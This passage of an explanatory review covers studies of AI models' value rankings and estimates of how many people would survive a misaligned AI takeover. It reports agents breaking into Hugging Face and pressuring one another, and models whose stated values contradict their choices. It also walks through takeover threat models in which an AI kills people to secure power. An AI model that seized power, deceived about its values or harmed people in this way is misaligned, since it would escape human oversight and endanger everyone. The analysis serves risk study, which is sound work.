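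*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between patients who needed a transplant. In contested cases, they often disagreed with most people. For example, many people would let a patient's dependent children partly make up for a criminal record, but models often did not let one offset the other. An AI can therefore care about everyone involved and still divide scarce goods in a way that most of them would reject.

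### What developers say they want

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's published Model Spec set out how the companies want their models to behave. Chiu and colleagues drew their 16 values from the constitution and the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. The values include truthfulness, care, privacy, justice and freedom, so the companies' stated aim is much closer to concern for people than to indifference.

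The models agreed less on which of these values should take priority. The leading models from all the companies ranked privacy first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, but GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI that is supposed to mark only the technique of a student's essay notices a veiled cry for help about trouble at home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to tell a human supervisor, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

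A model can rank low for care without being indifferent. The models that stayed silent may have been respecting the student's privacy, while those that spoke up acted more like the protective parent in Hinton's proposal.

Anthropic has also begun to take into account what its models seem to want. According to Hung, the company promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of retired models, and to interview each model before retiring it and publish its answers. If developers consider models' interests, they will have to decide what to do when those interests conflict with people's.

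Mazeika and colleagues propose leaving such choices to a citizens' assembly. They simulated one with profiles based on US census data and retrained a model to match its preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. But an assembly can only supply the values, and developers would still have to make sure that a much more capable AI kept them.

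### From answers on a test to an AI with power

Chiu and colleagues found that a model's ranking of values, inferred from its choices in the dilemmas, helped predict its risky behaviour in a separate test, HarmBench. These choices were more informative than what models said about themselves. When asked directly which values mattered most, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers that bore little relation to their choices, and Claude's tended to run the other way. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth out of 16 when asked, but first when they had to choose.

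Even those choices had no real consequences in nearly all of these studies, since no model was lost when it sacrificed itself for a human and nobody died when it chose an AI. Agents with real access to computers can behave in ways that the questionnaires didn't cover. Soffer and colleagues mention the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, called themselves "the swarm" and strongly pressured one another to conform.

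Inferring anything about a superintelligence is harder still. The bias that Bo and colleagues found had partly reversed about 18 months later in newer models from the same companies. A superintelligence might differ from today's models far more than those two generations did from each other. Trends across models of different sizes don't solve this problem, because even the largest models in these studies were far less capable than a superintelligence, and none was in a position to take over.

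A good result is also weaker evidence than a bad one. Companies train models to give answers that people approve of, so a model would probably say that human lives come first even if it wouldn't act that way when nobody could stop it. If a model ranks itself above people despite this training, developers have a reason to worry, but they should first check that it gives the same ranking when the question is reworded and when it has time to think. It is not clear that GPT-4o would have done so.

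## Estimates of how many people would survive

We can learn very little about a superintelligence from tests on present models, so anyone who estimates how many people would survive an AI takeover has to rely mostly on judgement. The estimates range from most people living to nearly everyone dying. Most of them assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, so they are not predictions that this will happen.

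### The chance of a takeover and the chance of surviving one

Forecasts of AI takeover are separate from estimates of survival, and they have been changing fast. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). By November he thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He would expect "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

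Multiplying these figures by the chance that a takeover would kill most people gives the chance of mass death from a takeover. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, which implies a 50% chance of mass death if a takeover happens. He added that his numbers had about half a significant figure.

It is harder to work backwards from an estimate of extinction risk to the chance that a takeover would cause extinction, because the same estimate fits different assumptions about how likely a takeover is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. If takeover were the only route to extinction, his estimate would fit a 40–80% chance of takeover if a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, or a 10–20% chance if all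 of them did.

A survey from February 2026 has the same limitation, because its question combined extinction with outcomes in which people survive but are powerless. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent thought extinction was less than 10% likely but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The attendees mostly work on such risks, so they are probably more worried than other experts.

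### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Ryan Greenblatt explains how he reached his estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes*, though he calls it low-effort and very speculative. He defines extinction as a takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He excludes cases where well-informed people choose to die out or turn themselves into something else.

He starts with the danger that an AI's industry makes Earth uninhabitable:

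1. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs in charge have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they care a little or because someone else would reward them for it.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because rival AIs are racing each other. Since 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, the chance that a motive exists and suffices is roughly 70%.
3. He gives a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AIs would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. That would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to about 72%.
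4. Some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth at all, which helps a little more.

This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Total toll, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
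| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Adding them slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts cases in which more than one of the three would have caused extinction. If the three are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

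In the 75% of cases without extinction, he thinks about 35% of people would die on average. Expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive. This is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

### Why slight concern does little during the takeover

Suppose an AI would give up a share *v* of everything it hopes to gain in order to keep people alive, and killing them would raise its chance of winning by *d*. If losing would leave it with nothing, it spares them only when *v* is greater than *d*. An AI with a *v* of one billionth would kill everyone to raise its chance of winning by two in a billion. Even with a *v* of one thousandth, Greenblatt's threshold for a large motive, it would spare people only if killing them raised that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So a preference that would save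 people from boiling oceans after the AI had won could have almost no effect while it was still fighting. Human survival would have to be one of the AI's main aims to make much difference at that stage.

How many people die then depends mostly on whether killing them helps the AI take over. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill the majority of people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would probably kill more, because it would be less able to ensure that it wins without killing people. Earlier failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and mass killing could provoke a stronger response than gradually accumulating power would.

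Greenblatt also points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. One commenter objected that people who stage coups need someone to rule over, whereas an AI could release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few citizens. But those rulers have to sell their minerals to foreigners, who may impose sanctions after a massacre, whereas an AI that had taken over the world would have no foreign customers.

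Killing everyone is also much harder than killing most people. According to Scientific American, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and spread out and the warheads couldn't irradiate all the farmland. A virus designed to kill everyone might kill more people. But if a violent takeover left survivors, their fate would then depend on the AI's industry, and a small concern for humans on the AI's part could matter again.

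### How much depends on the first number

One commenter on the *Notes* accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that any small motive exists at 10–15% at most. If it is 12%, the chance that the motive exists and suffices is 0.12 × 0.8, or about 10%.

The effect on extinction is just as large. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone, so the chance of extinction should be at least roughly the chance that there is no motive:

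| Chance of any small motive | Chance that it exists and suffices | Chance of no motive |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 15% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 35% | 28% | 65% |
| 12% | 10% | 88% |

Someone could therefore agree with Greenblatt about everything else and still conclude that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

The commenter's number is so low mainly because it assumes a takeover has happened, which makes the AI less likely to care about people. If developers had made an AI that still cared about people after becoming superintelligent, they would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. Greenblatt answers that ordinary commercial training could produce a little concern as a by-product, without much success at alignment.

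In a later comment, Greenblatt gave separate estimates for two reasons AIs might keep people alive. He thought it 35% likely that AIs would care enough themselves to use a ten-billionth of their resources for this. He thought it 75% likely that distant benefactors would give them a reason to, provided that the AIs were interested in such trades and nobody offered them more for something else. If the two are independent and the conditions hold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his original 85%. Without the benefactors it would be 35%, so his optimism depends more on them, though nobody has observed them, than on the AIs' own kindness. He had also become somewhat more pessimistic by then, and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35%.

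Another commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes* argued that trade was at most 50% likely to save people and kindness at most about 25%. If the two are independent, those limits allow a survival chance of up to 62%, not far below Greenblatt's 70%. But the commenter doubted that trade was even 10% likely to save people, and put kindness much lower than 25%. Lowering trade to 10% while leaving kindness at 25% would bring the total down to 32%.

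The estimate depends as much on the second number as on the first. Another critic thinks Greenblatt has it backwards and that small motives fail by default, because an AI may slightly prefer that people live but want an extra galaxy more. If a small motive failed 80% of the time instead of 20%, the chance of survival would be only 17%, even with the 85% unchanged.

### Rival estimates

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects that about 89% of people would die in a takeover. He thinks a superintelligence would most likely kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have to remove them as a threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once they fail. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half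 of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill half the passengers.

Levin's overall forecast is a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant kept in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. The figure of 89% follows if the first two outcomes are counted as the takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average. On that reading, he leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If takeovers with no deaths made up ten of the 63 percentage points, the expected death toll from a takeover would fall to about 70% of humanity.

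Levin's argument about extremes doesn't by itself refute Greenblatt's estimate that an average of 35% of people would die in cases without extinction. That average could come from many outcomes in which few people die and some in which nearly all do. Levin and Greenblatt differ more over how often a takeover would be deadly at all.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful than either. In 2026 he estimated that if AI disempowered humanity, the species would have perhaps an 80% or greater chance of surviving beyond 2100. Disempowerment is a broader condition than Greenblatt's, since people can lose power gradually without anyone seizing it, and 2100 is much sooner than 300 years from now. His estimate is also only for the survival of the species, which could continue even if most people died.

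At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page on their book's website, that superintelligence will "with high probability" kill everyone if developers continue on their present course. Their estimate is conditional on someone building superintelligence rather than on a takeover, though they expect building it to lead to one. In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano thought a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people.

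### Surviving with almost nothing

Even the hopeful estimates cover only whether people would stay alive, and survivors would have no power and only a minute share of resources. An AI that gave up a billionth of the universe to spare people wouldn't necessarily give them that billionth, because most of the loss would come from galaxies moving out of reach while the AI was delayed. The survivors might get only a shelter, which these estimates would still count as survival. If the AI did give them a billionth, and four billion galaxies like ours were within reach, each of eight billion people could have about 50 stars.

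Greenblatt thinks the future would probably be much worse after a takeover even if everyone lived, because AIs would decide what happened to nearly everything. He therefore says people's plans shouldn't depend much on whether a takeover would kill 25% of them or 90%. Christiano takes a similar view. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, in his November 2026 lectures, called a takeover "a terrible situation" and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during it or soon after. Christiano had said earlier that he cared a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people died.

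Soares cares mostly about what becomes of the universe, and he suspects that most people would too if they thought it over. One of his critics replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them they will almost certainly die would then mislead them about what matters most to them if it is false. Another participant had the opposite worry, that someone who heard that a takeover brought a 50% chance of a long and comfortable life might prefer it to a halt in AI development, which could mean dying of old age. That gamble might be reasonable for an 85-year-old who cared only about staying alive, but it would also put every child's life at risk.

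A few people doubt that it would be bad for humans to lose the future to AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they would welcome a universe full of strange and happy minds, but don't expect a hastily built superintelligence to create one. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the galaxies with flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that instead fills them with elaborate puppet shows, all different, that nobody is there to watch.
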